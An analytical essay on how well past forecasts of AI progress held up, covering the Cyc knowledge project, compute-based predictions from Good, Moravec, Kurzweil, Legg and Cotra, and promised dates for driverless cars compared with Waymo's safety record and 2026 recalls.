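Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. The first published plan, *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), illustrates the problem with an example from a medical expert system. If the doctor asks whether the patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has it. This rule seems sensible to us because we know what doctors, patients and questions are. The program has none of this knowledge and would apply the rule in the same way if every term were a meaningless code. It therefore can't take into account that the patient might have misheard, forgotten or lied. Cyc was meant to work out such exceptions from general knowledge about communication and memory.

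The same store of knowledge was supposed to make learning easier. People mostly learn something new by relating it to what they already know, so a program that knows almost nothing can hardly learn. Lenat's solution was to write the first part of this knowledge by hand. He explained in a later article, also called *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), that the knowledge would then reach a critical mass and the program could collect more by understanding language and learning for itself.

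Lenat and colleagues planned to start with about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, encoding both what each article stated and what its author assumed readers knew. The entry on coke, the fuel, defines it as what remains after coal is heated without air. It omits the fact that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients, which a reader must know to understand why anyone would make coke. Encoding this unstated knowledge soon became the main work, because an encyclopedia leaves out what everyone knows.

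### From one assertion to an answer

A worked example in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) shows what Cyc did with such knowledge. One of its assertions is that people love their children. In logical notation:

∀x ∀y ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

This reads: for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y. Now suppose that someone sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc has to answer whether that person is smiling. The situation and the question also go into logical form. The inference engine, the part of the program that draws conclusions, then assumes the opposite of what it wants to show, that the person is not smiling, and looks for a contradiction. In outline:

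1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so people love their daughters. This person therefore loves this daughter.
2. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows that the daughter has taken her first step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment, and learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy. The person is therefore happy.
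4. Happy people smile, which contradicts the assumption. The answer is yes.

The chain of steps also serves as the explanation if a user asks why.

Cyc's chains of reasoning are arguments rather than proofs, because almost everything in Cyc is true only by default. Parents love their children, for example, but some do not. Such exceptions matter more as chains get longer, and Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps. If each step held 99% of the time and the exceptions were independent, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time. Cyc collected arguments for and against each answer and preferred the more specific ones, rather than multiplying probabilities in this way. If Fred is a Spaniard, he probably speaks Spanish at home, but if he also lives in Vitoria, where (in their example) most residents speak Basque at home, Cyc prefers the conclusion that he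 speaks Basque. Cyc also assigned each assertion to a context, so it could name several Jedi in the world of *Star Wars* and none in the real one.

### Two problems the plan had treated as solved

The 1985 plan assumed that AI researchers had long understood enough about representing knowledge and reasoning with it, but that "no one has sat down and done it". Representation and reasoning both turned out to need years of work.

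Cyc first stored knowledge in frames, structured entries with labelled slots, such as "colour: gray" in the entry for coke. Frames could not easily express a sentence like "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", which describes a belief about a wish. By the late 1980s the team had moved to a much more expressive logical language, and according to Liu the rewrite undid some of the earlier progress.

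The new language made reasoning very slow, because it brought back the combinatorial explosion. To speed it up, Lenat's team added specialised reasoners, each fast at one sort of problem, such as working out whether one place lies inside another. Cyc had 20 of them by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. It also kept a general theorem prover as a last resort, until the team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They switched it off around 2013, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. The project was founded on the idea that general knowledge would make programs flexible, but it ended up reasoning with a large collection of special-purpose methods.

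### The forecasts and the outcome

Lenat gave unusually specific estimates. In 1985 he estimated that entering some 30,000 encyclopedia articles, at one paragraph per person per day, would take about 150 person-years, and that the whole project would last roughly a decade. In 1986 he put the effort needed to complete Cyc much higher. By 1991 he was naming a break-even point, at which Cyc would gain knowledge faster by reading than from its human teachers.

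| Date | Knowledge entered by hand | Effort | Expected or actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 estimate | About 30,000 encyclopedia articles | About 150 person-years for entry | Encyclopedia largely encoded in about a decade |
| 1986 estimate | At least 250,000 rules | At least 1,000 person-years, probably twice that | A complete Cyc |
| 1991 estimate | About 10 million facts | Not given | Break-even in 1994 or 1995 |
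| Outcome, as Liu reports it | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years and $200 million | No sign of general intelligence by 2025 |

The project eventually took almost exactly as much effort as the higher 1986 estimate. Lenat accurately judged how much work his team could put in, but not what that work would achieve. The final number of assertions was 120 times his 1986 minimum and three times the 1991 break-even point, though rules, facts and assertions are not quite equivalent units.

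The predicted date also slipped. In 1995, with a million assertions entered, Lenat wrote that the project was approaching the point where it could support language understanding and machine learning, and that hopes for both in the next ten years were "very high". Cyc was supposed to learn to read once it had enough common sense, but in 2023 Lenat and Marcus conceded that its understanding of English was often not good enough. They suggested using a language model to translate sentences into Cyc's logic. In one trial, OpenAI's GPT-3 produced a promising formula for a question about touching a blue object in Paris, but the formula wrongly represented the date as the thing doing the touching.

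If we count from 1984 and take 1995 as the predicted year for learning by reading, the delay ratio for Cyc itself will be at least 42 ÷ 11, or 3.8, at the end of 2026. One could still argue that Cyc needs 100 million assertions, or a billion, but no result could refute that claim, and it differs from the one Lenat made in 1991.

Lenat deserves credit for admitting the risk. The 1985 plan described what failure would look like at each stage, and in 1995 he recalled that he and his co-founder, Mary Shepherd, had started "knowing we had little chance of success, but seeing no alternative but to try". His 1989 prediction, quoted by Liu, was much bolder. It said that around 2000 nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc.

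### A real gap that text helped to close

Lenat was right that programs lacked common sense and needed it. Bar-Hillel had made the same point about translation in 1960 with his example of the box in the pen, which Lenat reused. Lenat also compared "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" with "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence." A reader cannot work out from grammar alone who "they" are in each sentence, but can do so by knowing a little about police and demonstrators.

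Lenat thought that people could close the gap by hand and that they had to. In 1995 he asserted that statistics about which words occur together "do not resolve such questions", which was his most consequential mistake. Language models learn from such statistics by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text, and after years of scaling they routinely handle sentences like these. Even Lenat and Marcus granted that the chatbots of 2023 could talk about almost anything and were ahead of Cyc in this respect. If those chatbots count as machines that learned by reading, the capability took 39 years instead of 11, a ratio of 3.5.

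He had a serious argument against learning common sense from text, that nobody bothers to write down the obvious. A web search for whether people believe that cats can breathe finds no page that answers the question. But writers constantly rely on such unstated facts. A story in which someone rescues a cat from a pond makes sense only if cats need air, and a model that has to predict how thousands of such stories continue will do better if it learns this.

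In 2023 the models were still unreliable. ChatGPT told Lenat and Marcus that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then said there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. It also gave a doctor a reference to a nonexistent journal article. More facts would not have prevented the first error, because the model had just stated the fact it needed and failed to use it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) maintains that language models have remained untrustworthy and brittle as their use has spread. That judgement dates from June 2025, several model generations ago, so it is weak evidence about how often the systems of late 2026 make everyday mistakes. It is perhaps more telling that the only breakthrough Khoja and Hiscott thought might still be needed was in continual learning, not common sense.

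### The case for Cyc

Cyc did find paying customers. *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (MIT Technology Review, 2016) describes a system that let doctors search for patients by typing questions in ordinary English and explained each match. Banks and financial firms were working on similar tools. In one possible case of insider dealing, the program inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had once sat next to each other. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for chains of cause and effect that could explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. Some chains implied other effects, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, which researchers could check against patients' records.

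Liu acknowledges that Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, was unusually stable financially for a small technology firm. But he finds that all its known commercial uses relied on standard methods that larger companies also sold, and he finds no evidence that Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage. Cyc also never performed on public benchmarks. Its secrecy makes both praise and criticism hard to check, and the 2025 paper on trustworthy AI suggests that being closed may have limited Cyc's influence on other researchers.

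Cyc's admirers mostly defend the attempt. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but admitted that he had never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, doesn't expect anyone to replace a language model with Cyc, but argues that getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it "still must be done". The best support for this view is that Cyc can show every step behind an answer and the source of every fact it used, which would be valuable in medicine or law, where a plausible answer can be wrong. This is a good reason to combine explicit reasoning with language models, as Lenat proposed in his last years. That proposal is much more modest than his original claim that enough handwritten common sense would let a machine learn everything else.

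## Computing power as the missing ingredient

While Lenat tried to supply the knowledge that machines lacked, a few researchers believed that machines were mainly too slow. This view was attractive in practice because computers were getting cheaper at a measurable rate. If researchers could work out how much computation a human mind needs, they could use the trend in computer prices to estimate roughly when machines could match it.

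### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published four forecasts about machine intelligence in eleven years. Muehlhauser traced all four. In 1959 Good expected a "really useful artificial brain" in twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that a machine able to design better machines and take over the hardest problems of science would arrive in 1978. In 1965 he thought that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, give or take ten years.

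The 1962 forecast depended most directly on size. Good thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which is handicapped by its small brain. He expected a machine with a baby's intelligence to then cost many times more, and a baby Newton only slightly more than that. Once educated, the baby Newton could design its own successor. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

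In *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (Good, 1966), Good wrote that besides money, designers would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought or both. His expected wait grew from 16 years in his 1962 forecast to 24 years in his 1970 one. No machine yet meets his definition of ultraintelligence, so at the end of 2026 the delay ratio is at least 4 for the 1962 forecast and at least 2.3 for the 1970 one.

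### From the retina to the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the argument from computing power much more precise. His adviser at Stanford, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked ideas. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. Moravec was trying to make a robot see using one of those computers, a PDP-10, and concluded that the machine was hopelessly slow.

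*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10 computer took 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Allowing for shortcuts, Moravec reduced the figure to about 100,000. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly". He thought engineers could close a millionfold gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow "perhaps by the next decade".

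After that date slipped, Moravec redid the calculation for his 1988 book *Mind Children*. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) restates his estimate that matching the retina takes a billion computations a second and matching the whole brain takes ten trillion. If prices kept falling at the same rate, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the whole-brain figure before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

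The fullest version is Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, which measures speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

1. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second, or 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
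3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.
4. Human-like machines make economic sense once such a computer costs about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

According to Moravec, a single AI program could typically use about 500 MIPS in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS would take a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. If speed doubled every year, as it seemed to be doing in the late 1990s, programs would reach that level in about 2016. They would reach it in 2024 at the 1980s rate of one doubling every 18 months, and in 2033 at one doubling every two years.

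The third step is the weakest because it assumes that the rest of the brain does a similar amount of useful computation per unit of volume to the retina, which is an unusually well-understood piece of nervous tissue with one fixed job. In 1988 Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead, and switching to volume raised his estimate of the computing power required tenfold.

He used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, had the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no independent way to measure that fraction, and a hundredth or a half would have sounded equally plausible.

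### The hardware arrived first

Moravec's predictions about hardware were good. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, reported that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed 10 trillion operations a second for about $6 million. That was several years early and under budget, a delay ratio of about 0.7. (The same page recalls the 1988 forecast as being about a $10,000 computer, a good reason to check the book.)

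| Estimate | Operations a second | Expected hardware | When it arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, after a ten-year project costing billions | Largest supercomputers had passed this speed by 1998 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million machine before 2010; $1,000 machine by 2030 | $6 million machine by 2004; $699 graphics card in 2017 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 machine before 2030 | Graphics cards under $1,000 around 2020, using low-precision arithmetic |

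The comparison with graphics cards is slightly generous, because they are only part of a computer and reach these speeds only on calculations they can do in parallel. Neural networks, however, need exactly that kind of calculation.

General intelligence did not appear when the hardware did. According to the Foresight Institute, a $30 million IBM supercomputer exceeded 100 trillion operations a second before IBM had built its successor, Roadrunner, which was running by 2008. Moravec's answer was that AI advances with the computers its researchers can actually use, and that these had stayed at around 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Once researchers got faster machines in the 1990s, programs began to read print, transcribe speech and steer cars. The economist Robin Hanson asked him whether, in that case, the field should buy supercomputers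 for a few researchers and fire the rest.

In at least some of his writing, Moravec also expected intelligence to arrive later than the hardware, on dates that have not yet passed. The description of *Mind Children* reproduced by the Social Science Research Council puts machines equivalent to people in reasoning, perception and action forty years away, which would be 2028. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected computers doing 100 trillion instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

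### Training, data and algorithms

Moravec's figure is for the computation needed to run a mind. Producing a mind through deep learning takes a separate and much larger computation. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. A home computer that met Moravec's requirement of 100 trillion operations a second would have needed about 32 years to train even GPT-3.

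He partly foresaw this in his 1998 paper, where he imagined factories in which computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's would learn from large sets of examples, and the makers would then copy the results into every robot. A computer that powerful could have trained GPT-3 in about 12 days. But he doubted in the same paper that anyone would devote a $20 million machine to making one artificial human when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". AI companies have since spent far more than that on single models because, as his point about copying implies, one trained model can serve millions of people.

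Data was a second requirement. In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Moravec wrote that intuition needs "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". But he had no graph of how the supply of knowledge would grow, and the web did not exist when he made his 1988 forecast. The web later provided much of the text for language models.

Better algorithms were the third, and the evidence on them favours Moravec more than McCarthy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, notes that researchers had proposed many successful deep-learning methods decades before there was enough computing power to make them competitive. But new ideas still mattered. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and between 2012 and 2019 better methods cut the computation needed for one image-recognition task by a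 factor of 44.

### Kurzweil and Legg

Ray Kurzweil used a similar calculation to reach the best-known predicted date. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. The result, 20 quadrillion calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's figure. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2019 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2019, graphics cards at around that price were still more than 100 times too slow.

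Kurzweil's earlier predictions help show how far to trust his 2029 date, but their score depends heavily on who grades them. The reviews he commissioned of his forecasts for 2009 imply that 94% and 86% were correct, while volunteers recruited by Armstrong's team put the figure at 42%. Armstrong and colleagues thought even 42% was surprisingly good, but they called Kurzweil's assessment of himself "very inaccurate" and said it cast some doubt on his later predictions. That inaccuracy is also a reason to be wary of letting him judge whether the 2029 forecast has come true. His bet with Kapor is a better test because it has written rules.

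In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he gave the same odds in 2023. He has credited Kurzweil's book with persuading him that computing power and data would both keep growing exponentially. By the end of 2026, 15 of the 17 years in Legg's forecast will have passed, and 27 of the 30 in Kurzweil's.

### Cotra's biological anchors

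Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, moved the calculation from running a mind to training one. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when a project could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She did not know which biological quantity the training would have to match, so she used six and gave each a weight:

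| Anchor | Operations needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^37 | 20% |
| All computation by nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

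She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates were much too low. For the brain-sized networks, the total computation is the computation per second of experience, multiplied by the number of seconds it takes to measure whether a change helped, multiplied by the number of such trials. The time needed to measure whether a change helped, which she called the effective horizon length, could be anything from a second to several years, and she named it as her biggest source of uncertainty.

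Cotra then estimated how quickly such training would become affordable. She assumed that computing prices would halve about every two and a half years, that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending would rise to at most 1% of the largest economy's output. This gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

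In 2022 she moved that median to about 2040, mainly because she had come to think that automating AI research would be enough, a lower bar than automating science in general. In early 2026 she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecasts for software, made only weeks earlier, already felt much too conservative. She gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research by the end of the year, which had not happened by early December.

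Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the original error mostly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. Her assumptions implied that effective computing power, which combines hardware, spending and better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold. She came close on prices and spending, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. She had relied on the image-recognition study and had acknowledged spending the least time on this part.

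By a rough calculation, the difference in growth rates moves the forecast by about ten years. Getting from GPT-3 to the medium-task anchor requires a 300-billion-fold increase. At 3.6-fold a year that takes about 21 years, until 2041, and at 10.7-fold it takes 11 years, until 2031. Cotra's dates were later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow. When John Crox put the corrected rates into a later version of the model, it gave 2030.

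Cotra's critics disagreed about what was wrong with her estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make her calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten answers that no such change has come, and that Cotra's estimates barely move if only the most plausible anchor is kept. Its *Open Thread 422* includes a less familiar objection from the reader David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra took algorithms to be around 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing solar panels with leaves and dialysis machines with kidneys. Schneider-Joseph objects that those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are little help in judging the algorithms of 2020.

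### A working method or a lucky date

If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computation moves these forecasts by only five years. Kurzweil's requirement was 200 times Moravec's, a difference of about 11 years at that rate. This tolerance for error is a strength, since nobody can measure the brain's computation accurately. But it also makes agreement between the forecasts weak evidence that any of them has the right threshold, because a wide range of guesses about the brain leads to dates in the first half of this century.

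The failed forecasts were based on much the same reasoning as those that now look good. Moravec's predicted dates ranged from the 1980s to 2050, and his estimate of the computing power required rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998. With so many forecasts, a few were likely to give dates near the present, and selection bias favours the ones that people still quote. Armstrong and colleagues found that published dates for human-level AI varied widely, showed no sign of converging, and did not visibly differ between experts and others.

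If general intelligence arrives in 2028 or 2029, that will be closer to one success for one argument than to several, because the forecasts of those dates were not independent. Legg took his date partly from Kurzweil, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups, one of them a tight-knit circle of futurists.

Intermediate predictions are a better test, because there are more of them and the dates for some have already passed. Moravec predicted the price of hardware well, and he was broadly right that more of it would revive ideas that had seemed dead. He was less accurate about the order in which abilities would arrive. In 1998 he compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction on the highest peaks beside locomotion and hand-eye coordination,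 but machines learned to hold a fluent conversation well before they could reliably tidy a kitchen. The lack of computing power was a real obstacle, and its price was predictable enough to suggest when large neural networks would become practical. The comparison with the brain has proved much less reliable, since machines passed Moravec's figure years ago and Cotra's anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion.

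## Driverless cars and the last few percent

In the 1990s, faster computers made it practical for programs to steer cars. In the summer of 1995, two Carnegie Mellon University researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, crossed the United States in a minivan while a computer steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the pedals themselves. The general public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 25 years later, even though the trip could easily have suggested that automatic steering was nearly finished.

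Driverless cars are a good test of the idea that a system which works most of the time is almost finished, because companies promised them by particular dates and American regulators make companies report crashes. However, even a car that drove perfectly would not be generally intelligent. Driving also probably overstates the delay for work that people can check before relying on it, such as a mathematical proof, because nobody can check a lane change before the car makes it. It is a better guide to jobs in which a mistake causes harm immediately.

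### Promises made between 2012 and 2020

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. By then Tesla and several older carmakers had made promises of their own.

| Claimant and date | Promise | Due | Outcome by late 2026 | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020 | 1.6 |
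| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable self-driving models | 2020 | None on sale | At least 1.9 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | Complete autonomy | 2017 | No car drives itself on all roads in all weather | At least 5.5 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A mass-produced taxi with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 | At least 2 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | A small paid service in San Francisco from 2022; GM stopped funding it in 2024 | 2.5 if the small service counts |
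| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars, enough for a million trips a day | About 2022 | About a fourteenth as many trips | At least 2 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | 2020 | Not achieved | At least 7 |

Counting in whole years inflates the last ratio. Measured in months, from April 2019 to the end of 2020, it is about 4.5. These promises are also famous, so the sample is subject to selection bias.

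Musk came closest to a pure claim that few obstacles remained. In July 2020 he told a conference in Shanghai that there were "no fundamental challenges remaining" for a car that can drive itself anywhere, only "many small problems", and that Tesla would have the basic functionality complete that year. When Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee sat in the passenger seat. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, Musk thought the remaining work was grind. He may have been right that each problem was small, but he badly misjudged how many there were and how long it would take to find them. Musk has since given dates for AGI as well. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team in 2020, later drew on that experience for a slower AGI forecast.

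### Why rare events dominate

Human drivers set a high standard, at least when it comes to killing people. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, or one every 92 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, worked out how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they are no worse:

1. Suppose the cars kill at exactly the human rate. The chance of driving one mile without a death is then R = 1 − 0.0000000109.
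2. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is R^*n*.
3. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than the human one, we need a run so long that cars with the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time. That means R^*n* = 0.05.
4. Solving for *n* gives ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R), which is roughly 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles.

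A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than people takes much more driving if the difference is modest. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and cars 5% safer would need 215 billion.

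Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. The absence of deaths was almost no evidence that the cars were safe, because cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would have had an 87% chance of covering the same distance without killing anyone. Google could learn more from minor crashes and from the moments when its test drivers took over.

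This calculation doesn't explain the whole delay. Waymo didn't have to drive 275 million miles before it opened its service to the public in 2020, and a comparison with human drivers that it published several years later covered only 7.1 million driverless miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would pass the same test. Developers also test their cars in simulations and on closed tracks.

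The rarity of events delayed the engineering more directly. A team first fixes whatever goes wrong every day, then whatever goes wrong every month. A problem ten times rarer takes ten times as much driving to observe, and ten times as much to confirm that a fix has worked. The minivan of 1995 needed a human to steer for about one mile in 55. Most of those miles would not have ended in a crash, let alone a death, so the figure can't be compared directly with one death in 92 million miles. But the two numbers are more than a million-fold apart, and a success rate of 98% does not show how much of that gap remains.

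### Waymo's record in late 2026

Waymo's growth has been fast but hard to predict. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* noted that weekly rides had risen from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that at this pace they would probably reach a million by early 2026. By November 2026 they had reached a little over half a million, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026, *Fortune*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September alone, although nearly half the miles Waymo drives carry no passenger.

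Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police records and adjusting for the streets its cars use most. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, it reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had just over 1,000, and about 3 serious ones instead of 58. The reduction in injury crashes is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

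These are the company's own numbers, but its method was peer-reviewed in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and outsiders can download the data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found a large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

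The two analyses differ on San Francisco. The Institute found a crash rate only 35% lower there, compared with 76% lower in Phoenix, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, mainly because it estimates that the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The analyses don't count the same crashes, so they could both be right. Waymo's advantage does not seem to be in serious doubt, but its size clearly depends on the human benchmark.

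Waymo's total mileage is very close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement would be 250 million, which Waymo has passed. This does not settle the question of deaths, because the calculation assumes that none occurred, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. In one, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The national rate also includes driving on rural roads, on freeways and in snow. Waymo itself says it has too few miles for a statistical conclusion about deaths. The software also keeps changing, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua, so miles from 2023 are weaker evidence about the cars of 2026.

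Freeways have gone less well. Waymo began taking passengers on them in California in November 2025. It stopped in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed in late July, according to Holt (2026) in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. It also recalled thousands of vehicles that might drive past signs closing a ramp, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The problem came back, and Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In another case, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic.

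On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo then issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. The recall over closed freeway lanes had no permanent fix by the end of November, so Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other recall concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) traces it to a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem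 before it filed the recall. Federal investigators are also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. Most of the known violations came after that update.

Closed lanes, hand signals and school buses are good examples of unlisted gaps, because none of the promises in the table mentioned them. A learner driver can usually handle all three after being told once. Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and Waymo's injury comparison leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. A car can therefore be much safer than people on average and still make mistakes that hardly any licensed driver would make. Its average safety is a good reason to let it carry passengers on city streets, but those mistakes are a good reason for a regulator to restrict where it goes. California acted on both reasons in 2026.

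### Demonstration, service and general availability

How late driverless cars have been depends on what counts as their arrival. For example, Brin promised in 2012 only that ordinary people would be able to "experience" the technology within five years.

| Event | Date | Delay ratio for Brin's promise |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration: a blind man, Steve Mahan, rides alone through Austin in a Google car | 2015 | 0.6 |
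| First service without a driver: Waymo opens to the public near Phoenix | 2020 | 1.6 |
| General availability: anyone can get a driverless car for nearly any trip they would otherwise drive | Not by the end of 2026 | At least 2.8 |

Brin's promise was early, moderately late or very late, depending on what counts as fulfilling it. The Phoenix service is probably the fairest test, since one invited passenger is not "ordinary people" and Brin did not say that the cars would go everywhere. If looser demonstrations counted, the promise would have been fulfilled before he made it, because the minivan crossed the country 17 years earlier.

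Other promises can be judged against only one of these events. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said in March 2015 that his eleven-year-old son would reach driving age in four and a half years and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need a licence. Only general availability would have met that goal, because a teenager in California couldn't have relied on a demonstration in Austin or a service in the Phoenix suburbs. By that standard, the ratio is at least 2.6.

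Waymo repeats similar stages in each new city. In Dallas, it opened to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone on 4 August (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026), but it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that it served 14 cities in September, which is a real business but far from general availability. Even where it operates, remote staff can advise a car that cannot interpret its surroundings. Reimer objects to calling this autonomous driving, while Waymo cites an outside audit that found its remote assistance consistent with the industry's definition of autonomy.

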